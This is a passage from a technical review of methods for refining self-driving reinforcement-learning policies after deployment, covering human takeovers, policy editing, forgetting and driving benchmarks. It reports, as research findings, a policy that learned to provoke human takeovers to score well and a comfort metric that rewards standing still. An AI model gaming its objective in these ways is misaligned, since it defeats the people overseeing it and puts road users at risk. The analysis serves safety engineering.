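On the new bend, SOAR-Flow was safe in 19 of 20 trials (95%) and the fixed controller in 17 (85%). If the two were equally good and the four failures were split between them at random, SOAR-Flow would do at least this well about 30% of the time. Its improvement over imitation, which was safe in 11 trials, is much harder to explain by chance, with a corresponding probability of about 0.4%. Both calculations treat the trials as independent, although all of them used the same layout.

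The evidence that SOAR-Flow outperforms the fixed controller is stronger in the figure of eight. SOAR-Flow finished it in 15.36 seconds on average, compared with 16.72 for the fixed controller, a difference of more than four times either method's standard deviation. It also kept slightly more distance from the obstacles, 0.80 metres against 0.78.

With one side blocked, fine-tuning cut the correction rate from 4.31% to 0.68%. At ten decisions per second, that is still about one correction every 15 seconds. Since the policy completed all 20 trials safely without the filter, many of these corrections probably restored a safety margin rather than prevented a collision. All three layouts tested steering around obstacles, so they provide little evidence about learning among other drivers.

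### Using the learned policy only where it is better

A car can keep an older policy and use the new one only where it is likely to do better, rather than trying to prevent every bad update. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) claim that their method of this kind guarantees that more training never worsens performance. They report that it matched or beat the default driving policy at every stage of training, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle. They demonstrated it at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing.

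Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the steps of a closely related method from the same group:

1. Draw several new datasets from the recorded drives. Each is as large as the original, but some drives appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Train a separate value network on each dataset, starting from different random parameters.
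3. Compare the networks' estimates for the learned policy's action. If they differ widely, the car has too little data or the networks have not learned it well.
4. Use the learned action only if the uncertainty is low and the action should do better than the baseline policy's. Otherwise, follow the baseline.

At a left turn across oncoming traffic, the baseline policy might choose to wait, with a value of 40. If five networks value the learned policy's decision to go at 47, 49, 51, 52 and 55, the car can go. If they value it at 20, 60, 65, 70 and 75, the average is higher, but the disagreement is a reason to wait. Zhou and colleagues report that in a simulated turn of this kind, the combined policy beat the baseline even when the learned policy was poorly trained, and improved with more data.

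The guarantee depends on whether disagreement between the networks reveals their errors. If a motorcyclist hidden behind a bus appears in one turn out of 1,000, and the car has recorded 500 turns, there is a 61% chance that none of the recordings includes one. All the new datasets then lack one too, so the networks can agree that going is safe. Their different starting parameters may make them disagree about a situation that looks unfamiliar, but a hidden motorcyclist doesn't change what the car observes.

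If the motorcyclist does appear in one recording, each resampled dataset has a 63% chance of including it, and the chance that none of the five networks trains on it is below 1%. The method therefore handles rare events much better if the car has already recorded them.

Frequent comparisons increase the risk. If the car compares the policies in 1,000 kinds of situation and each comparison has a 1% chance of wrongly favouring the learned action, about ten will be wrong.

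A policy can also beat a baseline while getting worse. If its return falls from 60 to 45 after an update, it still beats a baseline of 40. Zhou and colleagues' formal condition covers only the comparison with the baseline, so it would not rule out this decline. To show that the policy never gets worse, the car would have to compare each update with the previous version. Both comparisons use expected return, so a "better" policy could still have more collisions.

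### Learning from human takeovers

A person can also supervise a learning car and take the wheel when it makes a mistake. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, an influential version of this approach that needs no reward function. When the human takes over, the algorithm records the policy's proposed action and the human's actual one. It trains a critic to value the human's action above the policy's and spreads these values back to the states that led there. While the human does not intervene, the policy can try different actions.

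Without a penalty for takeovers, the policy can score well on this objective by provoking them, because takeovers put the human's highly valued actions into the data. In a test without the penalty, the policy drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed no drives on its own.

The takeover cost also has to allow for human reaction time. By the time the human intervenes, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, so a fixed cost would penalise the right action. A policy trained with a fixed cost never left its starting point. HACO instead charges

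1 − cos(angle between the policy's action and the human's)

where each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the two actions point in the same direction, the cost is zero. The formula ignores the size of the action, however, so if the policy brakes gently and the human brakes fully, neither of them steering, the cost is also zero. Only the critic can then teach the policy to brake harder.

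In MetaDrive, HACO trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the human controlled the car for 8,316 of them. The policy then reached its destination in 83% of drives on new roads. The best standard algorithm succeeded in 82%, but it needed a million steps and had 2,768 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO. HACO's policy drove too cautiously, often giving way at junctions, because the human usually rescued the car by slowing it down.

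### Takeovers on a real vehicle

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose group later developed SOAR-Flow, applied the idea to a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. The vehicle started with an untrained policy and learned for 100,000 steps at ten per second, which is about 2.8 hours, although the figure in the paper is roughly two. The algorithm assigned a value of +1 to the human's actions and −1 to the actions they replaced.

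For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the human took over often. Takeovers became rarer until about step 50,000, when the researchers introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The takeover rate then rose sharply before falling again. By step 80,000, the vehicle could complete the route alone, and it later handled an obstacle, a stationary vehicle and a busy junction on a second route.

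The experiment shows that a real vehicle can learn to drive a short route in a few hours under supervision. The paper doesn't report the number of test drives or failures, so it's unclear how reliably the vehicle drives the route. The jump in takeovers at step 50,000 is also relevant to refinement after deployment, because a policy that needed little help in familiar conditions needed much more when the traffic changed.

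### Improving on the supervisor

A policy that learns only from takeovers has little reason to drive better than its supervisor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore add a second stage, in which the human leaves and the policy learns from a reward. Their method, C-HAC, keeps the human-guided policy unchanged and trains a copy of it. At each step, it estimates the probability that the copy's action is better than the original's:

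Φ((Q_copy − Q_original) / √(σ_copy² + σ_original²))

The car uses the copy only if the probability that the copy has a higher return than the original exceeds 85%. If the estimated returns are 52 for the copy and 48 for the original, each with a standard deviation of 3, the probability is 83% and the car follows the original. If the standard deviations are 2, the probability is 92% and the car follows the copy.

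The 85% rule reduced the initial decline but didn't prevent it. Training the human-guided policy directly on the reward lowered its performance in simulation by 70%. Switching between the two policies by comparing their average estimates limited the fall to 50%, and the 85% rule limited it to 20%.

The paper also includes a proof implying that, with a threshold of 85%, the combined policy's return should never be lower than the human-guided policy's. The 20% decline suggests that the critic's estimates were not accurate enough for the proof to apply. The guarantee of continuous improvement has the same weakness.

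After another 950,000 steps, the success rate had risen from 83% to 91%, and collisions per test drive had fallen from 0.31 to 0.16. The researchers also describe tests on the Tianjin campus. These tests add little to the earlier evidence because the two papers report the same simulation results for the human-guided stage and nearly identical vehicle tests.

### Relying on an attentive supervisor

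Human supervision protects the car only if the human notices danger in time. The C-HAC paper cites a bound on the discounted probability of failure:

(ε + κ + γε²K / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the probability that the human takes an unsafe action, κ is the probability that the human fails to stop an unsafe action by the policy, and K measures how much the human tolerates before intervening. If the human never acts unsafely but κ is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 at γ = 0.99, or one failure in ten. For a bound of one in a million, κ would have to be one in 100 million.

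A supervisor also needs time to react. At 25 m/s, a car travels 37.5 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time, almost the entire 40-metre gap to the truck in the earlier example. As the policy improves, the supervisor has less to do and may find it harder to stay ready for the rare moments when they must intervene.

Missed takeovers can also reinforce bad actions, since the algorithm treats any action without a takeover as acceptable. In one HACO experiment, the human intervened less often but kept control for longer each time, and the policy's success rate was 39.7%, compared with 83% for frequent, short interventions. The experiment had a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

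Constant attention is tiring. Each HACO session lasted nearly an hour, and participants then rested for at least three hours. The researchers warn that an exhausted supervisor may give late or incorrect feedback. A test driver can work in short shifts, but the owner of a learning car may want to drive for several hours. C-HAC avoids this problem in its second stage by continuing to train without the human, but about 140 of its 176 training collisions in simulation occurred during that stage.

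## Repairing a deployed policy without losing its existing skills

A developer can retrain a deployed policy offline on situations where it failed, instead of letting the car learn on the road. But the retrained policy may fail in situations that the old one handled well. Suppose a policy brakes whenever it expects to reach another vehicle within two seconds, and it keeps hitting cars that pull out of side roads. Training on those crashes might raise the threshold to four seconds. That would prevent the crashes, but the car would also start braking in ordinary traffic for vehicles that are about to turn off. If the training set contained only failures, training would never penalize this unnecessary braking.

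### Forgetting in a parking simulator

A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different skills, so training on one skill can damage another. Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* by training a simulated car to park in four layouts. The spaces were first perpendicular to the lane, then diagonal at 25°, then diagonal at 50°, and finally parallel. The car trained on each layout for 500,000 steps with the standard algorithm PPO. It reached a 100% success rate in the perpendicular and diagonal layouts, but its success in each fell as soon as training moved on to the next. It never learned to park reliably in the parallel spaces.

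The researchers then added elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common remedy that discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The algorithm minimises

loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how strongly that parameter affects the policy's choices there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a follow-up, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much success the car lost in each earlier layout by the end of the sequence. The average loss was 90 percentage points without EWC and 76 with its best setting.

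When the researchers mixed the four layouts throughout training, the car did about as well in each as a car trained on that layout alone, so the network was large enough to hold all the skills. Keeping old data also helped. Soft actor-critic, which learns from a store of its last million steps, kept its skill at perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million, when newer data had replaced half of the perpendicular examples.

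A developer who still has the original training data can therefore mix it with data from the failures. But the parking experiments involved new tasks, so they don't show how much a driving policy would forget when retrained on its own crashes.

### States from which the policy can recover

Guan and Li propose recoverability policy editing, which leaves the original network unchanged and adds a correction only in certain states. They consider whole failure scenarios too coarse a unit for retraining. A recording of a crash may include ten seconds in which the policy drove correctly and a final half-second in which nothing could have prevented the collision.

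The method starts from the policy's feasible set, the states from which the policy can keep the car safe indefinitely. The earlier car, three metres behind a truck and closing at 5 m/s, was outside this set because its policy never braked harder than 3 m/s² and so needed 4.2 metres to match the truck's speed. Suppose a correction makes the car brake at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds. The car is then 1.77 metres behind the truck and closing at 3.2 m/s, and the original policy needs only 1.71 metres to match the truck's speed. The car is back in the feasible set, so the original policy can take over.

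Guan and Li call a state recoverable if it is outside the feasible set but some correction can safely bring the car back into that set in a finite time. If a car is one metre behind the truck at the same closing speed and can't steer clear, its state is neither feasible nor recoverable, because even hard braking can't prevent a collision.

The recoverable set can also exclude states that a different policy could handle. Guan and Li give the example of a motorway with a slip road and a construction zone, where the original policy can only keep to the centre of the main lane. A car in some positions on the slip road could stay safe under another policy but can't get back to the region where the original policy works. The method does not teach the car to drive in those positions.

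### Finding the two sets

To find the feasible set, the algorithm first sets F to 1 for every safe state and 0 for every unsafe state. It then changes a state's F to 0 if the original policy leads from there to a state where F is 0, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states where F is still 1 form the feasible set.

A second function, G, measures how quickly the car can recover from a state s. The recovery operator updates it as follows:

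- G(s) = 1 if s is in the feasible set;
- G(s) = 0 if s is unsafe;
- G(s) = β · max G(f(s, a)) over all actions a otherwise.

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the car takes action a in state s, and β is a discount factor below 1. If the fastest safe recovery takes n steps, G converges to βⁿ. At ten steps per second and β = 0.99, the car that recovers in 0.3 seconds has G = 0.97, and a car that can't recover has G = 0. Each update multiplies the largest error in G by at most β, so the estimates converge from any starting values.

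A real driving system has too many states to list, so Guan and Li train neural networks to estimate F and G. For F, they run the original policy in simulation. They label all states in a run 1 if it ends without a collision or road departure. Otherwise, they label every state up to the failure 0. If a run stops one second before a crash, this method wrongly labels its states 1.

### The gate

The edited policy is

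π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

where π is the original policy, δ is a learned correction and g is a gate with a value of 0 or 1. The gate opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. Between these thresholds it stays as it is, which prevents rapid switching. While the gate is closed, the output is exactly the original policy's.

Reinforcement learning trains only the correction δ, with a reward of 1 for returning to the feasible set and 0 otherwise. The correction shifts the planned path forwards, backwards or sideways at four points over the next two seconds, and fades to zero before the third second.

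### A vehicle from the side at a red light

One test scenario comes from a nuPlan recording. The car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s while another vehicle moves towards the main road from the side and then stops to let the car pass. The original policy keeps slowing for the light. At 11.3 seconds the other vehicle sets off again. The car brakes harder, but the two collide at 14.1 seconds.

With the edited policy, the gate opens at 9.0 seconds, and the correction makes the car accelerate. The gate opens again at 11.4 and 12.9 seconds, and the three corrections last 2.1 seconds in total. The car speeds up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, shifts slightly to the left and passes the other vehicle with 53 centimetres to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. When they removed the third, it still passed, with 45 centimetres to spare.

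The case also exposes two weaknesses. The method defines safety as avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, so accelerating towards a red light counts as a successful recovery if the car hits nothing. The other vehicle followed its recorded path, whereas a real driver might have reacted when the car sped up.

The network's estimate of the feasible set was probably wrong as well. The gate closed at 9.9 seconds because F had risen above 0.9, which should mean the original policy could drive safely on its own. But the car crashed without the second correction. The network could not have predicted that the waiting vehicle would set off again.

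### Results in 1,708 scenarios

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, including many rare and hazardous ones. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained all the parameters of the original policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios kept safe | Safe scenarios in total |
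|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 1,464 (85.7%) |
| Edited | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 1,568 (91.8%) |
| Retrained | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | 982 (57.5%) |

Retraining repaired almost as many failures as editing did, but it also caused 593 new ones, so the number of unsafe scenarios roughly tripled, from 244 to 726. Editing reduced the number by 43%, from 244 to 140. Guan and Li's headline figure of a 48% reduction doesn't count the 13 scenarios that editing made unsafe.

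Editing changed little else about how the car drove. In the scenarios that were already safe, the edited policy's average nuPlan scores for comfort, efficiency and compliance with traffic rules stayed within half a point of the original policy's. The retrained policy scored higher on efficiency but much lower on comfort and compliance.

The comparison overstates the advantage of editing over careful retraining. The retrained policy was trained only on scenarios where the original had failed, with no reward for keeping its old skills. The editing method used the same scenarios, but its gate protected the original behaviour. Guan and Li mention several standard precautions against forgetting, such as keeping part of the original training objective, but did not include them in the comparison. The parking results suggest that mixing ordinary scenarios into the retraining would have prevented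 many of the 593 new failures.

### Errors in the gate

The gate opened in 5.81% of the scenarios that the original policy drove safely, or about 85. The edited policy is identical to the original while the gate stays closed, so the 13 new failures must have occurred among these 85. About 15% of these unnecessary interventions therefore ended in a failure.

The gate opened in about 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, and the correction prevented the failure in 117 of those. It never opened in the other 42, either because the F network failed to detect the danger or because the G network predicted that recovery was impossible.

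Guan and Li prove that the edited policy keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible set or the recoverable set. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning the current state and the car's action fully determine the next state. It also assumes that the gate identifies both sets exactly. Other drivers violate the first assumption, and networks trained on runs of limited length violate the second. The 13 new failures would be impossible if the proof applied to the tested system.

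### Specialist modules for hard cases

*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), introduces R2SE, which also keeps the original network fixed but adds small trainable modules. R2SE is designed for end-to-end systems, which plan a path directly from camera and other sensor data. It first scores every training scenario by how badly the original policy drives and how uncertain its plan is, then trains the modules on the hardest 1% and some ordinary scenarios.

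Each module is a low-rank adapter, which changes a large table of parameters by adding the product of two narrow ones. For a 512-by-512 table, a rank-8 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 262,144 in the full table. The training objective combines rewards and safety costs with continued imitation of human drivers.

R2SE trains several adapters and compares their planned paths while the car is driving. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the car uses the adapters when they agree and returns to the original policy when they disagree too much, although their equation for the switch is reversed. Recoverability editing instead switches based on whether the original policy is about to fail.

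Liu and colleagues tested R2SE on 12,146 scenarios from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on nuPlan recordings. The average driving score rose from 87.0 to 91.6 out of 100. It reached 89.7 without the switch, and 87.9 with neither the switch nor the imitation objective. Elastic weight consolidation scored 88.6 but left 39.6% of hard cases unsolved, the largest share of any method compared.

The gains were smaller in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult closed-loop scenarios in the CARLA simulator. R2SE raised the success rate from 67.3% to 69.5%, or about five more scenarios. Success in emergency braking rose from 83% to 90%, but success in merging fell from 59% to 53%. The system can therefore lose skills even though its original parameters are unchanged, because the switch can still select the adapters in the wrong situation.

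### Learned corrections to throttle and brake

*ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) leaves the driving system unchanged and adds a separate network to check its decisions. One part of the network estimates how dangerous the current situation is, given the system's decision. Another part proposes one of ten levels of throttle or braking. The proposal replaces the system's decision only if the estimated danger exceeds a threshold and the proposal is more cautious. ADReFT works like a safety filter, but it learns from past crashes when to intervene and has no proof of safety.

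ADReFT can only make the car slow down more or accelerate less, so it could not have made the car speed up in the red-light case. It also can't steer. Recoverability editing can make the car speed up and can steer it.

Training starts with recorded simulations. The researchers label a moment dangerous if the car is within a metre of an obstacle or will crash within three seconds, and train the network to brake fully at those moments. This makes the network too cautious, so they then use reinforcement learning to teach it milder responses, penalising collisions and rewarding the network for keeping its changes to the system's decisions small when the situation is safe.

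Cheng and colleagues tested ADReFT in CARLA with two driving systems, Roach and Pylot. Each test included 200 scenarios in which the system had crashed and 200 in which it had succeeded.

| System | Method | Crashes prevented | New crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Rule based on time to collision | 58.0% | 3.0% |
| Roach | ADReFT before reinforcement learning | 87.5% | 12.0% |
| Roach | ADReFT | 90.5% | 5.5% |
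| Pylot | Rule based on time to collision | 42.0% | 1.5% |
| Pylot | ADReFT before reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Pylot | ADReFT | 78.5% | 2.5% |

The 80.5% improvement that Cheng and colleagues report is the average across the two systems after subtracting new crashes from prevented ones. ADReFT prevented a larger share of failures than recoverability editing did, but the two tests used different simulators, driving systems and scenarios. ADReFT also received the exact positions of all vehicles from the simulator, so its tests didn't measure how well it would work with perception errors.

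### When a repair does more harm than good

These test sets contained far more failures than everyday driving does. Half of the ADReFT scenarios and 14% of Guan and Li's were unsafe before the repair. When failures are rarer, any new failures the repair causes in previously safe scenarios matter more.

Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 100,000 scenarios. At the rates Guan and Li measured, editing would repair 48 of these failures and cause about 890 new ones. Editing would repair more failures than it caused only if the original policy failed in more than 1.8% of scenarios. This break-even failure rate is 5.7% for ADReFT with Roach, 3.1% for ADReFT with Pylot, and 47% for Guan and Li's retrained policy.

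The real break-even points are probably lower, because a gate should open less often in everyday traffic than in a test set full of hazards. But a car that failed in 1% of 20-second scenarios would fail about twice an hour, so the failure rate of any policy fit for release is already far below these points. The rate of harmful interventions in ordinary driving therefore matters more than the share of failures repaired. Neither study measured that rate on a representative sample of everyday driving.

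### Keeping constraints and old skills together

Over a vehicle's life, a developer may have to adapt its policy to many changes in turn. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define what such an adaptation should achieve. The policy should earn the highest return in the current task, subject to two conditions:

- in every earlier task, its return must be at most ε below that of the best policy found there;
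- in every earlier task and the current one, its expected cost must stay within the limit.

They tested eight algorithms on three simulated robots, none of which was a car. One robot had to run under a speed limit while repeatedly losing and regaining a leg. Another, an arm, had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. Their own method, Safe EWC, combines elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with a fixed penalty for safety cost. The table compares it with standard PPO, PPO with EWC, and two constrained methods: constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. Forgetting is the loss in performance when a task returns, as a share of the robot's gain from learning it.

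| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

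For the runner, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot less than the other methods in the table, but it earned a lower reward than PPO. For the arm, no method combined low cost, little forgetting and a high success rate. Safe EWC and the PID method forgot little mainly because they had learned little. The arm's costs varied so much between runs that their exact order is uncertain.

A policy can forget a constraint even if the constraint never changes. CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task came back later, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Coursey and colleagues tried to prevent this by protecting mainly the parameters that had been important in low-cost situations, but costs stayed about as high as with ordinary PPO. A separate safety filter avoids this problem because retraining the policy doesn't change the filter's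 rules.

The experiments were easier than driving in one respect, because the algorithms were given the exact time of each task change. EWC needs this information to save the old parameters at the right time. A car would have to detect for itself that rain had turned to sleet or that drivers in a new city merge differently.

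## Benchmarks and what they measure

Recoverability editing, R2SE and ADReFT were each evaluated on a different test, so comparing their repair rates can't show which method is best. Driving benchmarks differ in what they vary, what input they give the policy, how they score safety and how other road users behave. The table compares five of them, including Waymax, a fast simulator that runs scenes from Waymo's recordings.

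| Suite | What varies | What the policy receives | Other road users | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, safe driving | Generated roads, traffic and obstacles | Range measurements, own motion, route | Car-following rule | Time steps in collision |
| Bench2Drive | 220 short routes with 44 kinds of hazard | Simulated sensor data | Simulated traffic | A penalty for each infraction |
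| nuPlan | Recorded scenes from four cities | Map and positions of road users | Replay or car-following rule | Zero for serious failures, otherwise an average |
| NAVSIM | Recorded city scenes | Camera images, sometimes laser data | Replay | As in nuPlan, but for one four-second plan |
| Waymax | Recorded Waymo scenes | Map and positions of road users | Replay or reactive | Collision and off-road rates |

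### MetaDrive's safe-driving task

In this task, MetaDrive scatters broken-down vehicles, traffic cones and barriers over generated roads. Li and colleagues define the cost of each time step as

c = 1 if the car is in collision with a vehicle, an obstacle, a pavement or a building, and 0 otherwise

A collision does not end the drive, so one long scrape can add more to the total cost than several short impacts. The agent receives a separate reward for distance, speed and arrival.

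Li and colleagues trained three constrained algorithms with a cost limit of 1. All three exceeded it in the tests, with average costs between 1.71 and 1.90. Soft actor-critic with a fixed penalty reached the destination in 80% of drives at a cost of 3.38. With a Lagrange multiplier instead, it reached the destination in 71% of drives at a cost of 1.90. A network that imitated human drivers had the lowest cost, 1.00, but reached the destination in 1% of drives. Cost is a poor measure of safety without the success rate, because a car that doesn't get far has fewer chances to hit anything.

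Later papers changed the task, which makes it hard to name a current best result. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains its policy using a learned model of the environment, reports reaching the destination in every drive at a cost of 2.2. But it trained and tested on the same road, changing only where the vehicles started. The 2024 method with long-term and short-term constraints reached the destination in 91% of drives at a cost of 1.31, on maps it had not trained on. Keswani and Bhattacharyya assign a cost of 2 per time step instead of 1 and include road departures, so costs are comparable only within a paper.

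### SafeRL-Kit's comparison of algorithms

One early comparison under equal conditions came from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*. They doubled MetaDrive's traffic density and charged 1 for each time step in collision or off the road. Each of five algorithms trained for a million steps, in five separate runs:

- Safety Layer learns a linear estimate of the next step's cost and moves each action to the nearest one with an acceptable estimate.
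- Recovery RL trains a second policy, which takes over when the estimated risk is too high.
- The Lagrangian method uses one multiplier for the whole task.
- Feasible Actor-Critic uses a network to set a multiplier for each state.
- Exact Penalty Optimization, the researchers' own method, applies a fixed penalty only to expected cost above the limit.

| Algorithm | Drives that reached the destination | Cost per drive | Cost rate |
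|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Layer | 73% | 12.91 | 0.04 |
| Recovery RL | 78% | 14.18 | 0.05 |
| Lagrangian | 74% | 9.23 | 0.02 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 | 0.01 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 73% | 4.29 | 0.01 |

The two methods that correct actions had the highest costs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned cost and risk estimates, and to Safety Layer looking only one step ahead. The result is evidence against corrections based on poor estimates, but it doesn't apply directly to filters that calculate braking distances from a vehicle model.

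Exact Penalty Optimization also avoids the excess caution that ordinary fixed penalties can cause. In the truck example, with an extra penalty of 200 points for every collision, the best policy is never to overtake. If the penalty applies only to expected collisions above 0.001 per approach, the best policy overtakes on exactly 2% of approaches. The penalty still has to exceed the correct Lagrange multiplier, which is 145 in this example but unknown in most driving tasks.

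Zhang and colleagues don't define the cost rate. In Safety Gym, an earlier robot benchmark, the term means average cost per step over all of training. If it means the same here, the algorithms spent between 10,000 and 50,000 steps in collision or off the road while learning, or 17 to 83 minutes at ten steps per second. The table contains nothing newer than 2022, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

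### Hazards staged in CARLA

CARLA renders realistic images and can change the weather and the time of day. Its official test, the CARLA Leaderboard, gives each route a driving score:

driving score = percentage of route completed × p₁ × p₂ × …

Each infraction contributes one penalty factor p. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light or driving too slowly.

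Because the penalties multiply, the score depends heavily on route length. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once every 1.5 kilometres but completes every route. On ten routes of 150 metres, it averages 96 points, because nine routes score 100 and one scores 60. On a single 15-kilometre route with ten collisions, it scores 0.6 points.

Bench2Drive uses the short format, with 220 routes that are each about 150 metres long and contain one hazard. It leaves slow driving out of the driving score and reports it as a separate efficiency figure, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. An otherwise perfect drive with two penalties for driving too slowly therefore scores 49 under the Leaderboard's rules but 100 in Bench2Drive.

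In March 2026, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* reported a driving score of 86.97, which it called the best so far, and a success rate of 71.97%. The rule-based expert that supplied its training data scored 97.02. A policy can score near 87 and still crash often. For example, a policy that hit a vehicle on 28% of routes, but completed every route without other infractions, would score 88.8.

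The paper also notes that models train in the same simulated towns that Bench2Drive uses for testing, and compares this to a service restricted to a mapped area. *BLUE* (2026) uses two other CARLA suites, Longest6 v2 to test longer drives and Fail2Drive to compare 100 standard routes with 100 rare, difficult ones.

Bench2Drive's comfort score has a more basic fault. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., October 2026) found that it mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97. The paper's corrected version calculates comfort over distance, which reduced the correlation to 0.06. Refining a policy to raise the original score could therefore train the car to stand still for longer.

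SafeBench, another CARLA suite, can test a policy among vehicles controlled to cause crashes. Ruan and colleagues used it to show that their generator, ScenePilot, raised collision rates by 6.2 percentage points while keeping physically unavoidable crashes rare. Because stronger attacks can raise the collision rate even when the policy drives no worse, two policies' results are comparable only if both faced the same attacks.

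### The nuPlan closed-loop score

nuPlan's score combines four multipliers with a weighted average:

score = N × A × M × D × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2K) / 16

The letters stand for:

- N: no at-fault collisions. It is 0 after hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 after hitting one object such as a traffic cone.
- A: staying on the drivable area, scored 0 or 1.
- M: making at least a minimum amount of progress, scored 0 or 1.
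- D: driving in the right direction. It is 0.5 if the car travels two to six metres against traffic, and 0 if it travels further.
- T: keeping enough time to collision, scored 0 or 1.
- P: progress along the route compared with the human driver's.
- S: compliance with the speed limit, from 0 to 1.
- K: comfort, scored 0 or 1.

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Karnchanachari and colleagues count a collision as the car's fault if the car hits a stopped vehicle, a vehicle ahead, or one beside it during a lane change. They deduct nothing if another vehicle hits the car from behind, and they acknowledge that the score rewards conservative driving.

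Many papers use Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from 2023, scores 92.8 on it with replayed traffic and 92.1 with reactive traffic, according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026). *Mosaic* (April 2026) named Gigaflow the leading learned planner.

An average score of 92.8 could come from small losses in every scenario or from scores of zero in about 80 of the 1,118. *nuPlan-R* (2025) therefore also reports the share of scenarios with a score above zero and the share in which every core measure exceeds 0.5.

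The scoring rules can also penalise the right decision. If an accident blocks the lane, the car may have to use the oncoming lane to get past, which can reduce its nuPlan score to zero. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, an extension of nuPlan that includes such obstacles. At accident sites, interPlan removes the penalty for driving against the direction of traffic, and it gives a score of zero to a car that gets stuck behind the obstacle.

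### NAVSIM and fast simulators

NAVSIM asks for one four-second plan per scene. A controller then follows this plan in simulation, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The policy receives no new observations during those four seconds, so it can't correct a mistake or make one worse. In the notation above, the original NAVSIM score is

N × A × (5P + 5T + 2K) / 12

though it measures progress differently from nuPlan.

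The best planners now match the human reference on this score. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.8 for human drivers and 91.8 for its own planner. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reports 94.8 for a planner called DrivoR and 94.9 when a search refined its plans. Even a network that received only the car's own motion, with no information about other road users, scored 65.6 in Ye and colleagues' comparison.

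NAVSIM's second version multiplies the score by a driving-direction term and adds lane-keeping and further comfort measures. On its standard test set, Ye and colleagues' planner scored 89.6, compared with 94.5 for human drivers.

Waymax and GPUDrive run many recorded scenes in parallel on graphics processors or similar chips, which makes them useful for training as well as testing. *CarPLAN* (2026) reports separate Waymax rates for arrival, leaving the road, collision and progress. This makes it harder for good progress to hide collisions, but it doesn't provide a single ranking.

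### Two drives, three scores

Suppose a car brakes hard for a pedestrian and the vehicle behind bumps into it. The contact lasts five time steps. The car covers 80% of the human driver's distance and fails the comfort test, but has no other faults. On a second drive, the car travels eight metres against traffic in one second to pass a parked van. It hits nothing and loses no other points.

| Score | Bumped from behind | Driving against traffic |
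|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive cost (lower is better, limit 1) | 5 | 0 |
| nuPlan score (out of 100) | 81 | 0 |
| Original NAVSIM score (out of 100) | 75 | 100 |

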